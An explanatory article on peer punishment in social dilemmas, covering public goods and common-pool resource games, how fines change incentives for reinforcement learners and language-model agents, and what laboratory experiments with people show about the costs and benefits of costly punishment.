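# Peer punishment among learning agents: how agents that penalise each other change the incentive to cooperate

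## Social dilemmas, learning agents and peer penalties

In peer punishment, members of a group enforce cooperation by penalising one another, usually at some loss to themselves, without a central authority. Economists and biologists have studied it for decades in laboratory games with people. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have also built it into simulated worlds where artificial agents learn by trial and error, and more recently into games between language models. All of this work starts from the social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (serving itself at the group's expense), but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate.

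Litter in a public park is an everyday social dilemma. Carrying rubbish home from a picnic takes some effort, so each visitor does slightly better by leaving it behind, but if everyone does, they spoil the park for themselves. The example comes from *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014).

### The public goods game

Experimenters usually study the problem with a public goods game. Each of *n* players receives *y* tokens and decides, at the same moment as the others, how many to put into a common project. If player *i* contributes *g<sub>i</sub>* tokens, its payoff, in the notation of Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, is

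$$\pi_i = y - g_i + a\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1 < na.$$

The first two terms are the tokens the player keeps. The last is its return from the project, where *a* is the amount every player receives for each token contributed, including players that gave nothing. The inequalities on the right create the dilemma. A player that contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back only *a*, which is less than 1, so it loses. But the token returns a total of *na* across all *n* players, which is more than 1, so the group gains.

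Fehr and Gächter used four players, 20 tokens each and *a* = 0.4, and Pfattheicher and Keller later used the same values. With these numbers each contributed token costs its owner 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6. If all four players contribute everything, the project receives 80 tokens and pays each player 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps its 20. A lone defector among three full contributors does best of all: it keeps 20, collects 24 from the project and ends with 44, while the other three get 24 each. The formula gives the remaining cases, for players that contribute either everything or nothing:

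| Other players contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing 20 | Payoff from contributing 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

Defection pays 12 tokens more in every row. This makes it the dominant choice, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Some authors write the same game with a multiplier. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the project multiplies the contributions by a factor α and splits the result equally among the *N* players, so *a* is α/*N*. With α = 1.6 and four players, *a* is again 0.4.

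The two-player counterpart of this game is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) separate two motives for defecting. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it, and fear is present when mutual defection pays more than being the only cooperator. The four-player example has both, since 44 exceeds 32 and 20 exceeds 8. The Stag Hunt has only fear. A joint hunt pays best and a lone stag hunter gets nothing, so an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate has no reason to defect. In the public goods game, however, an agent gains 12 tokens by defecting even when the other three are certain to contribute.

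### Shared stocks that regrow

Unlike a public good, which depends on what agents contribute, a common-pool resource such as a fishery, pasture or groundwater basin depends on how much they leave behind. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a resource that agents have difficulty excluding one another from, and where whatever one agent takes is no longer available to the rest. If the resource is renewable, its flow (the new fish each season) depends on the state of its stock (the fish in the sea), so overuse reduces future harvests as well as the present supply.

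Perolat and colleagues built a simulated version in which agents walk around a grid and collect apples. At each time step, the probability that an empty site regrows its apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. With more than four nearby apples the probability is 0.1, so the average wait is ten steps. It drops to 0.05 with three or four nearby apples and to 0.01 with one or two, where the average wait is 100 steps. With none it is zero, so a patch that agents have stripped stays bare until the game resets.

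The agent that picks an apple gets all of its value, while everyone shares the loss of future growth. Economic theory predicts that agents will keep taking apples as long as their own share of the damage is smaller than their gain from taking one more. An agent that recognises the problem can't solve it alone, because the others will take whatever it leaves.

Here, unlike in the public goods game, whether an action counts as defection depends on the state of the stock. Taking an apple from a full patch does almost no harm, but taking the last one destroys the patch. Agents that penalise overharvesting have to tell these cases apart, even though the physical act is the same.

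### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent improves through trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action. Training pushes the policy toward a high discounted return, the sum

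$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,$$

where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, the default in the apple world, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

Perolat and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning. Each agent uses a neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took toward the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent explores by acting at random on some moves and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. The share of random moves falls from 100 percent to 10 percent over training.

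Researchers model a world shared by several agents as a Markov game. At each step, every agent picks an action, and these actions and the current state of the world determine, with some chance involved, the next state and each agent's reward. The game is partially observed if each agent sees only part of the state. In the apple world, for instance, an agent can see up to 20 squares ahead. A one-round game such as the prisoner's dilemma is a special case with a single state that every agent sees in full.

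In a larger world, no single move amounts to cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues apply those words to whole policies. They compare the long-run returns when agents follow a cooperative or a defecting policy, and they call the game a sequential social dilemma if the returns have the same ordering as the payoffs of a social dilemma.

Most agents in this literature are independent learners. Each trains its own policy on its own reward, shares no parameters with the others, and treats them as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Calling such an agent "selfish" means little more than that it is trained only on its own reward.

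### Why independent learners drift toward defection

Suppose four learners repeatedly play the one-round public goods game with no memory of earlier rounds, and each contributes all 20 tokens with some probability that it adjusts as it learns. Whatever the others do, a learner raises its own average payoff by 0.12 tokens for each percentage point it lowers that probability, so all four lower it. But when the other three each lower theirs by one percentage point, the learner loses 0.24 tokens. Each learner's average payoff therefore falls from 32 tokens toward 20, even though every change it makes is an improvement given what the others are doing. Experience doesn't reverse the decline, because the losses come from the other learners' changes, and a learner that contributed more would only lose more.

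The same thing happens in the apple world, which is a richer setting. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably and came close to the best possible policy. Groups of agents with the same learning algorithm did well at first, while they were still moving more or less at random, but then became so good at finding apples that they wiped out the stock. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start. Shortsightedness alone probably doesn't explain this collapse, since the same kind of learner shows restraint when it doesn't have to share the future harvest.

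If agents meet repeatedly and remember past encounters, a partner can answer defection by withholding cooperation, so cooperating may then be in an agent's interest. But repeated games have many equilibria (outcomes that no agent can improve on by changing its own behaviour alone), and universal defection is one of them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, give two reasons why independent learners often end up defecting. Nothing steers them to the better equilibrium, and each learner's environment keeps changing as the others learn, but standard algorithms assume a fixed environment.

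Still, the drift is only a tendency and depends on how the agents are trained. Weis and colleagues trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents that met only another learner collapsed into mutual defection, while agents that spent half their episodes against randomly drawn fixed strategies converged to cooperation. Their explanation is that varied opponents force an agent to identify its opponent and adapt within the episode. An agent that adapts can be pressured, and when two such agents pressured each other, both became more cooperative. When the researchers told the agents at the start which opponent they had, defection returned.

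Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that an even simpler factor, variation in learning rates, can determine whether agents cooperate. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which cooperating costs the cooperator *c* and gives the partner *b*. Each learner adjusted its probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and its probability of cooperating after the partner defected. The first probability minus the second is *r*. An extra unit of cooperation costs *c* and brings back *br*, where *r* is the partner's, so cooperating benefits a learner only if its partner's *r* exceeds *c/b*. The population ended in unconditional defection when all learners adjusted at the same rate. When the rates varied, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives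 some defections, because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for cooperation to become worthwhile again. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) similarly describes regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection for two Q-learners, depending on the learning parameters.

This kind of reciprocity already penalises defectors, but in a group it also harms contributors. In the four-player game, a player that responds to one defector by withholding its own 20 tokens reduces the payoff of each of the other three players by 8 tokens. Peer punishment lets the player penalise only the defector.

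### Penalties from peers and from a central authority

One response to social dilemmas is to change the agents, for example by training them to care about the group. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, point out that for language models this requires every developer or user to choose to do it. In their tests, models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 almost always defected in one-shot dilemmas. They instead propose leaving the agents selfish and changing the game. They compare repeated play, reputation (new partners can see an agent's record), mediators to which agents may hand over their decision, and contracts that attach payments to actions. They prove that selfish agents can sustain cooperation in equilibrium under versions of all four. Where the game repeats, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so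 these mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation.

Peer punishment belongs to the same family, though it isn't on that list. Agents keep their existing actions and gain one more. In the public goods game, punishment happens in a second stage, where players see what each of them contributed and may spend some of their own payoff to reduce someone else's. In Pfattheicher and Keller's version, one token spent removed three from the target, a fine-to-fee ratio of 3. In grid worlds, the usual tool is a time-out beam, which removes the agent it hits from play for a fixed number of steps. The agent that fires it loses some harvesting time. Both forms of punishment are meant to deter defection, and contributing becomes the selfish choice once a defector can expect to lose more than the 12 tokens it gains.

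Peers can also reward one another, which raises the group's total payoff whenever the recipient gains more than the giver gives up. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that peer punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the target, and nobody receives what they lose. Punishment can therefore leave a group better off only through the defection it prevents.

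Peer penalties differ from other penalties in who decides on them and who bears the cost. *Internal vs. External* (2026) defines costly peer-to-peer punishment as a rule under which an agent voluntarily pays to reduce another's payoff, and distinguishes it from administrative penalties, which an overseer or the simulation applies. The word "punishment" can refer to either. In 30 runs in that study, language-model agents deliberated over rules for their own group and often included penalties, but all the penalties were administrative.

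Forms of punishment also differ in when players pay for them. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared peer punishment with "pool punishment", in which players pay in advance for a kind of police force. A peer punisher paid €0.50 for each player they punished, whereas a player supporting the police paid €0.50 in every round, even if no one defected. Peer punishment therefore costs little once cooperation is established, while the cost of pool punishment stays the same.

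*Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* notes that giving a central authority sole power to punish removes the opportunity for retaliation and prevents conflict between punishers who disagree about what a fair contribution is. The evidence on whether peers or an authority punish more effectively is mixed. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment was more effective, but also work suggesting that an authority is more effective when group members elect it.

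A central penalty requires an overseer with the authority to observe every artificial agent and change its payoff, and agents with different owners may have no such overseer. Peer punishment requires only an extra action, but independent learners may not use it well. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave several standard learning methods a punishing action and found that this alone often failed to produce cooperation.

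Peer punishment has two recurring problems. The first is second-order free riding, in which an agent contributes its share and benefits from the cooperation that punishment secures, but leaves the punishing to others because it lowers the punisher's own payoff. The second is antisocial punishment, in which agents penalise those that cooperated.

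## How a penalty changes which action pays

A fine deters defection if defecting raises an agent's expected losses from fines by more than the agent gains from defecting. Let *g* be the gain from defecting and *F* the total fine, whether it comes from one punisher or several. Suppose the fine falls on a defector with probability *p* and on a cooperator with probability *q*. Defecting then adds *g* − *pF* to an agent's payoff, while cooperating adds −*qF*, so cooperation pays when

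$$(p-q)F > g.$$

Economists use the same inequality for courts. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, write it as

$$\frac{f}{g} > \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2},$$

where *f* is the fine, ε<sub>1</sub> is the chance that an innocent person receives it (*q* above) and ε<sub>2</sub> is the chance that an offender escapes it (1 − *p*). Both errors weaken deterrence, and equally so. A missed offender makes crime cheaper, and a false conviction makes honesty dearer.

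This symmetry depends on people caring only about average payoffs. Rizzolli and Stanca show that false convictions do more damage when people are risk-averse, because an innocent person pays the fine without the proceeds of the crime to offset it. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so the symmetry holds for most artificial agents.

In the four-player public goods game, withholding all 20 tokens gains 12. If the others always fine defectors and never fine cooperators, the fine has to exceed 12 tokens, and at a fine-to-fee ratio of 3 they must together spend more than 4. The requirement rises quickly as targeting gets worse:

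| Chance that a defector pays (*p*) | Chance that a cooperator pays (*q*) | Fine must exceed | Punishers must together spend more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 24 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no fine deters | – |

If *q* is larger than *p*, a heavier fine makes defection more attractive.

Deterring defection doesn't guarantee that the group is better off. With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and a fine just above 15, four full contributors each lose about 1.5 tokens per round to mistaken fines and spend another 0.5 imposing them. That leaves 30 of their 32 tokens, still well above the 20 they would get if everyone defected. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.4, the same two losses come to 24 and 8 tokens, which wipes out the whole payoff. (A lone defector has only 44 tokens anyway, so it couldn't pay a fine of 60 without going into debt.)

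Fines can also vary with the size of the offence. Withholding one token gains a player only 0.6. If any shortfall brings the same fine, a player that has decided to withhold one token may as well withhold all 20. Larger penalties for worse acts give offenders a reason to do less harm, which Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, call marginal deterrence.

### Why a learner needs repeated fines

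The condition depends only on the expected fine, so a fine of 30 imposed half the time deters as well as a fine of 15 imposed every time. Gary Becker concluded from this in 1968, as Polinsky and Shavell restate, that if people are risk neutral and detection is expensive, the state should set the largest possible fine and catch fewer offenders. His argument assumes that people know the odds. A calculating player that knows *p*, *q* and *F* can stop defecting before anyone has punished it, but an independent learner finds out about a fine only by losing reward.

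Suppose a Q-learner plays the one-round game and each payoff moves its estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way toward that payoff. The other three players always contribute, and the learner starts with accurate estimates of 44 for defecting and 32 for contributing. The others now begin to fine every defection by 15 tokens. Defecting therefore pays 29, which is already less than 32, but the first fine lowers the learner's estimate only from 44 to 42.5. After *n* defections the estimate is

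$$29 + 15(0.9)^n,$$

which drops below 32 at the sixteenth. If the punishers give up after ten rounds, they have paid for ten fines and the learner still prefers to defect. A fine of 30 works after five defections.

Another drawback of occasional fines is that the learner's estimate of the payoff from defecting keeps changing. If the learner loses 30 tokens in half of its defections, the estimate averages about 29. Three unpunished defections in a row lift it from 29 to about 33, and the learner starts defecting again. Becker's proposal to punish less often but more severely therefore probably works less well when offenders learn by trial and error.

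Exploration also brings *p* and *q* closer together. Suppose a punisher would fine every defector and no cooperators, but makes a share ε of its decisions at random and imposes a fine in half of those. Then it fines a defector with probability *p* = 1 − ε/2 and a cooperator with probability *q* = ε/2, a difference of 1 − ε. At 10 percent exploration, the fine in the four-player game has to exceed 13.3 tokens instead of 12. At 100 percent, where many training runs begin, cooperators and defectors are fined equally often, so a fine of any size leaves the incentive to cooperate unchanged.

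Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, measured this kind of gap in a grid world and called it a "teaching signal". The wider the gap in how often two behaviours are punished, the more easily an agent learns which to avoid. Their agents also learned what to punish by observing the group's sanctions. In one variant, the agents kept updating that judgement throughout training, and collective return (which here includes losses from punishment) rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest one possible cause: exploring agents kept punishing cooperators by accident, and the group learned from this that cooperators deserved punishment.

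Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Defecting gained an agent 0.1 per neighbour. Only cooperators punished, and they penalised each neighbouring defector with probability 0.2. A penalty *F* should therefore deter defection against a cooperating neighbour if 0.2*F* > 0.1, which means *F* must exceed 0.5. But when each act of punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 0.4, the share of cooperators first fell from about one half, and it recovered only in runs with a penalty of at least 0.63. At 0.62 it fell almost to zero, compared with 47 percent without any punishment.

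So a weak penalty was much worse than none. Punishing others lowered an agent's own payoff, and an agent in this model could avoid that loss by defecting, so the loss made cooperation less rewarding. In such a setting, the expected fine has to cover the gain from defecting plus the payoff a cooperator expects to lose by punishing.

### A gradient argument for cooperation

Tang and colleagues derive a threshold for agents that learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the probability of each action in whichever direction raises the expected return. They use the multiplier form of the public goods game, with *n* agents, an endowment *e* that each agent contributes or keeps, and a multiplier *r*. Let *p<sub>c</sub>* be the probability that each other agent contributes, δ the fine that each punisher imposes on a defector, and *b* the agent's expected spending on punishing others. The expected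 payoffs from contributing and from defecting are

$$r_c = p_c\frac{(n-1)er}{n} + \frac{er}{n} - e - b,$$

$$r_d = p_c\frac{(n-1)er}{n} - (n-1)\delta - b.$$

The gradient has the same sign as the difference between them. The first term and *b* appear in both lines and cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)\delta.$$

With five agents, an endowment of 1 and a multiplier of 3, a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.6, a net loss of 0.4. A defector receives four fines of δ each, so the gradient is positive when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. This condition does not depend on *p<sub>c</sub>*, so it is the same however few of the others contribute. When δ exceeds this threshold, learning should raise the probability of contributing from any starting point.

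This is the deterrence condition with *g* = 0.4, *F* = 4δ, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. The argument depends mostly on the last two values, which mean that every agent recognises every defection, never mistakes a contribution for one, and always punishes at full strength. The fine δ has to exceed 0.2 if only two of the four others punish, and 0.4 if only one does.

The agents in this derivation also punish by rule, without weighing whether a fine is worth its cost. *b* cancels only because an agent spends the same amount on punishment whether or not it contributes. The derivation does not address who would bear that cost voluntarily.

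In simulations of the same game, cooperation needed larger fines than the derivation suggests. Tang and colleagues varied the fine and the cost of imposing it from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. When the fine was at least 0.3, all agents learned to cooperate at every cost. At 0.2, which is twice the theoretical threshold, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to weak deterrence combined with a high cost that interferes with learning. The interference may arise because an agent's spending on punishment depends on what the others did, so a high cost makes its reward vary for reasons unrelated to its own choice to contribute.

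### When a threat to punish is credible

Selfish players in a single game have no reason to impose the fines, because the contributions are final by the time they see who defected. A player that spends 4 tokens to take 12 from a defector gets nothing in return. If selfish players can work out in advance that nobody will punish, they will all defect. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as the problem with explaining cooperation by punishment. Large penalties can make defection unprofitable, but players then do better by leaving the punishing to others, which is called second-order free riding.

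The plan "contribute, and fine anyone who doesn't" is still an equilibrium, because if everyone follows it, nobody defects and nobody has to give up reward to fine anyone. Game theorists exclude such plans with a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires a plan to be in each player's interest from every point in the game onward, including points that players would never reach by following it. This plan fails the test once someone has defected. Independent learners don't reason backward like this, but they can also abandon punishment, because an agent that loses reward by punishing and gets nothing back will lower its estimate of punishment's value until it stops punishing.

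Repeating the game a known number of times doesn't by itself give agents a reason to punish. The final round is just a single game, so nobody punishes in it, whatever happened earlier. Play in the second-to-last round then can't affect what follows, so nobody punishes there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this as the Chainstore Paradox.

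With no fixed end, a player that refuses to punish can lose future cooperation. Suppose all four players contribute, and if someone defects, a designated player spends 5 tokens to fine it 15. If that player refuses, everyone stops contributing for good. Refusing saves 5 tokens now but lowers the player's payoff from 32 to 20 in every later round. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if

$$\frac{12\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 5,$$

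which holds for any discount factor γ above 5/17, or about 0.29. The players could also do without fines and simply stop contributing after any defection. But then the threat has to outweigh the full 12 tokens that a defector gains, and γ must exceed 0.5. Fines thus allow less patient players to cooperate, and a single defection no longer ends cooperation for everyone.

This example is one case of a general result, the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version that uses only credible threats in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If players are patient enough, an endlessly repeated game has an equilibrium for any achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff. With three or more players, the proof needs an additional technical condition.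 They also showed that a long game with a known end can come close to any of these payoffs if players are slightly unsure of one another's motives, so the backward argument depends on all players being certain that the others are selfish.

The theorem covers bad outcomes as well as good ones. Suppose a rule requires each player to destroy 5 of its 20 tokens every round and contribute nothing, and the group fines anyone who disobeys or fails to impose a fine. If the fines are heavy enough and the players are patient, obeying is in each player's interest, even though everyone ends up with 15 tokens. The rule couldn't last without a punishment stage, because any player could then guarantee itself 20 tokens by keeping its endowment. Boyd and Richerson (1992) make this point in their title, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

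### Changing payoffs and selecting equilibria

Vinitsky and colleagues distinguish two ways sanctions can help a group. Sanctions can change the payoffs so that the game gains a cooperative equilibrium, or they can steer the group toward one of several equilibria that already exist. In the four-player game, a fine of more than 12 tokens that is certain to be imposed changes the payoffs enough to make contributing the dominant choice, leaving no other equilibrium to select.

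If only contributors punish, the outcome is less settled. Suppose each contributor fines every defector 5 tokens, at a cost of 5/3 tokens per fine:

| Other players contributing | Payoff from contributing and punishing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 20 |
| 1 | 12.7 | 23 |
| 2 | 22.3 | 26 |
| 3 | 32 | 29 |

With the fines in place, an agent gets a higher payoff from contributing if all the others contribute, but otherwise it still does better by defecting. This makes the dilemma something like a Stag Hunt, with one equilibrium where everyone contributes and another where nobody does. A group of learners can reach either one, depending on where it starts and on chance.

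Simulations by Zhao and colleagues show this dependence. With identical settings, a penalty of 1 and a punishing cost of 0.525, some runs ended in widespread cooperation and others in almost complete defection. In a run that ended in cooperation, agents had learned on average to cooperate when at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood (themselves included) were cooperating, and to defect otherwise. Small clusters of cooperators could therefore grow if they formed before cooperation died out. When Zhao and colleagues gradually raised the cost and then lowered it, the level of cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling.

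Changing the payoffs so that cooperation is the better choice in every round may still not lead agents to always cooperate, because the repeated game can have other equilibria. Komatsu (2026), in *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game*, studied a two-player game in which added rewards or fines have already changed the payoffs in this way. Mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 0. When only one player cooperates, it gets 1 and the defector gets 2. If the game repeats and players remember the previous round, always cooperating is one of three equilibria in which both players follow the same rule.

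In the worst of them, each player cooperates only if both defected in the previous round, so the pair alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and averages 1.5 per round instead of 3. A player that cooperates out of turn gains 1 immediately but delays the next round of mutual cooperation. If γ is above 0.5, it loses more from the delay than it gained.

Komatsu then trained pairs of Q-learners on this game, 1,000 pairs for each setting. When exploration started at 100 percent, every pair learned always to cooperate, whatever its initial estimates. When it started at 2 percent, 823 pairs with blank initial estimates learned always to cooperate, and 13 learned the alternating pattern. Of the pairs whose initial estimates favoured that pattern, 993 kept it. Komatsu attributes the first result to the fact that a partner moving at random doesn't react to what an agent did before,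 so the agent learns the best action for a single round. Heavy exploration makes fines uninformative when the punishers are exploring, but here it helped the learners reach the better equilibrium.

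## What experiments with people show about costly punishment

People punish more than the theory of selfish players predicts. In experiments with real money, many people pay to fine low contributors, even ones they will never meet again, and contributions usually rise. It is much less clear whether the group ends up richer after fees and fines.

### Early sanctioning experiments

In Yamagishi (1986), *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, participants in groups of four decided how much to give to a public good and how much to pay into a shared punishment fund. Whoever had given least to the good then lost an amount that grew with the size of the fund. Participants paid into the fund, even though a selfish player would leave both the fund and the good to others. A strong sanction raised contributions to the public good. People who reported little trust in others gave less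 to the good when there were no sanctions, but they were more willing to pay into the fund.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) let participants in a common-pool resource game pay a fee to fine one another. The fine was two or four times the fee, and participants punished more often when punishing cost less. The same people played together repeatedly, without knowing how many rounds there would be. Fehr and Gächter point out that these participants could build reputations and expect to benefit later from having disciplined someone, so even a selfish player might have had a reason to punish.

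### Punishing people one will never meet again

Fehr and Gächter designed their own experiment to remove that reason. Students played the four-player public goods game described earlier, with ten rounds that allowed punishment and ten that didn't, and they knew these lengths in advance. Some groups stayed together throughout, while in other sessions a computer reshuffled 24 people into new groups every round. The screen listed contributions in random order and without names, so nobody could build a reputation or punish someone for what they did in an earlier round.

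In the punishment stage, a player could assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point removed a tenth of what the target had earned in that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, but later points cost more, and all ten together cost 30. One point against a lone defector who had earned 44 tokens therefore removed 4.4 tokens for a fee of 1, a fine-to-fee ratio of 4.4. Ten points removed all 44 tokens for a fee of 30, a ratio of only about 1.5.

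Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Final round, no punishment | Final round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of people contributed everything they had in the final round with punishment, while 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing in the final round without it. Contributions in the reshuffled groups stayed scattered between 0 and 20, with no common standard.

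Reshuffling leaves a small chance of meeting the same person again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions, with six rounds per condition, in which they guaranteed that no two people would meet twice. Contributions did not differ significantly from those in the reshuffled groups. Participants also punished in the final round, when nobody could gain from it.

The fines fell mostly on low contributors. In fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away roughly two thirds of that round's earnings. People who contributed more than the average received few points. Fixed-group members who were fined after keeping some of their tokens raised their contribution in the next round 89 percent of the time, and the average increase was 4.6 tokens.

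Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat credible. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had given 2 tokens when the rest had given between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a seven-point scale, but it was 4 when the rest had given only 3 to 7. Answers about an imagined meeting are fairly weak evidence of what motivated the players, though they match the fines, which were also larger the further a member's contribution fell short of the others'.

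People also responded to punishment faster than the simple learners described earlier. Contributions jumped in the first round after the punishment stage was added, before anyone had paid a fine, and dropped in the first round after it was removed. The Q-learner in the earlier example would have needed sixteen fines before it changed its behaviour. Fehr and Gächter note that models of selfish, backward-looking reinforcement learning can't explain these immediate changes, whereas people who expect others to get angry can adjust in advance.

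### Whether higher contributions pay for the fines

After subtracting fees and fines, Fehr and Gächter found that groups with punishment earned about 40 percent less in the first round than groups without it. Fixed groups began to earn more with punishment than without it in round 4, but reshuffled groups did not until round 9. By the last round, the gain was about 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in reshuffled groups. Punishment raised contributions from the start, but if the game had ended after three rounds, both kinds of group would have earned less with it than without it.

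The balance also depends on how much damage a fee can do. Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, had 120 people play the same game in fixed groups for ten rounds and changed only the fine-to-fee ratio. Since each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, their averages can be split into what the extra contributions brought in and what punishment destroyed. All figures are tokens per player per round:

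| Fine-to-fee ratio | Contribution | Gain from extra contributions | Loss to fees and fines | Earnings after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | – | – | 22.8 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 23.9 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 26.2 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 28.1 |

Punishment destroyed about as much of the participants' earnings at a ratio of 1 as at a ratio of 4, but it produced much more cooperation at a ratio of 4. At a ratio of 1, participants bought 230 punishment points in the first five rounds, yet contributions declined over time. At a ratio of 4, they bought only 70, and three quarters of players were contributing everything by the last two rounds.

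With six groups at each ratio, only the gains at 3 and 4 were statistically significant. Nikiforakis and Normann conclude in the published version that below some threshold of effectiveness, punishment can't stop cooperation from decaying and makes groups poorer. Other results they cite fit this threshold. Sefton and colleagues found no significant effect on contributions at a ratio of 1, while Fehr and Gächter found a significant effect at a ratio of 3 in a second experiment, from 2002. These two experiments also differed in other ways.

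In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both the fee for punishing and the fine it imposed, with an unusually broad pool of participants. Cooperation survived only when the fee was low and the fine was high. Yet participants earned least in that condition, because the fines destroyed more than the extra contributions brought in. A high ratio of fine to fee therefore seems necessary for a net gain but not sufficient.

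*Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025) suggests that paying people to punish can make others less cooperative. In its first experiment, with 950 people, one player decided whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the first, whatever the first had done. Some of the deciders knew that the third player would get a bonus for punishing, and this bonus lowered cooperation. The deterrence condition offers a plausible explanation, since a punisher who profits from every fine has a reason to fine sharers as well as keepers.

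### Ten rounds or fifty

The standard reply to the welfare objection is that most experiments stop too soon. Groups pay for punishment mainly in the early rounds, while they are establishing that defection will be punished, and benefit from it later. Even at a ratio of 1, where punishment lowered earnings overall, Nikiforakis and Normann's groups earned 22.7 tokens per round in the last five rounds, compared with 21.1 without punishment.

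*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) compared games of 10 rounds with games of 50. Punishment did not raise earnings in the short game. In the long one, groups that could punish contributed more and earned considerably more than groups that couldn't. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* quotes Gächter's explanation that free riders learn there are punishers in the group, so the threat is enough and the group rarely has to carry it out. This deterrence broke down near the end of the game. National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* describes players trying their luck at free riding or punishing with impunity once few rounds remained.

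*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) repeated the comparison over 30 rounds, with ten groups per condition and a fine-to-fee ratio of 3. In the first 15 rounds, earnings with and without punishment were almost identical, at 23.6 and 23.5 tokens. In the last 15, they were 27.7 with punishment and 22.7 without. This supports Gächter and colleagues, although the difference over all 30 rounds was not statistically significant. The advantage also depended on players being unable to retaliate. In a third condition, where players could see who had punished them and retaliate, earnings in the last 15 rounds were 24.3 tokens, not significantly above those of the groups without punishment.

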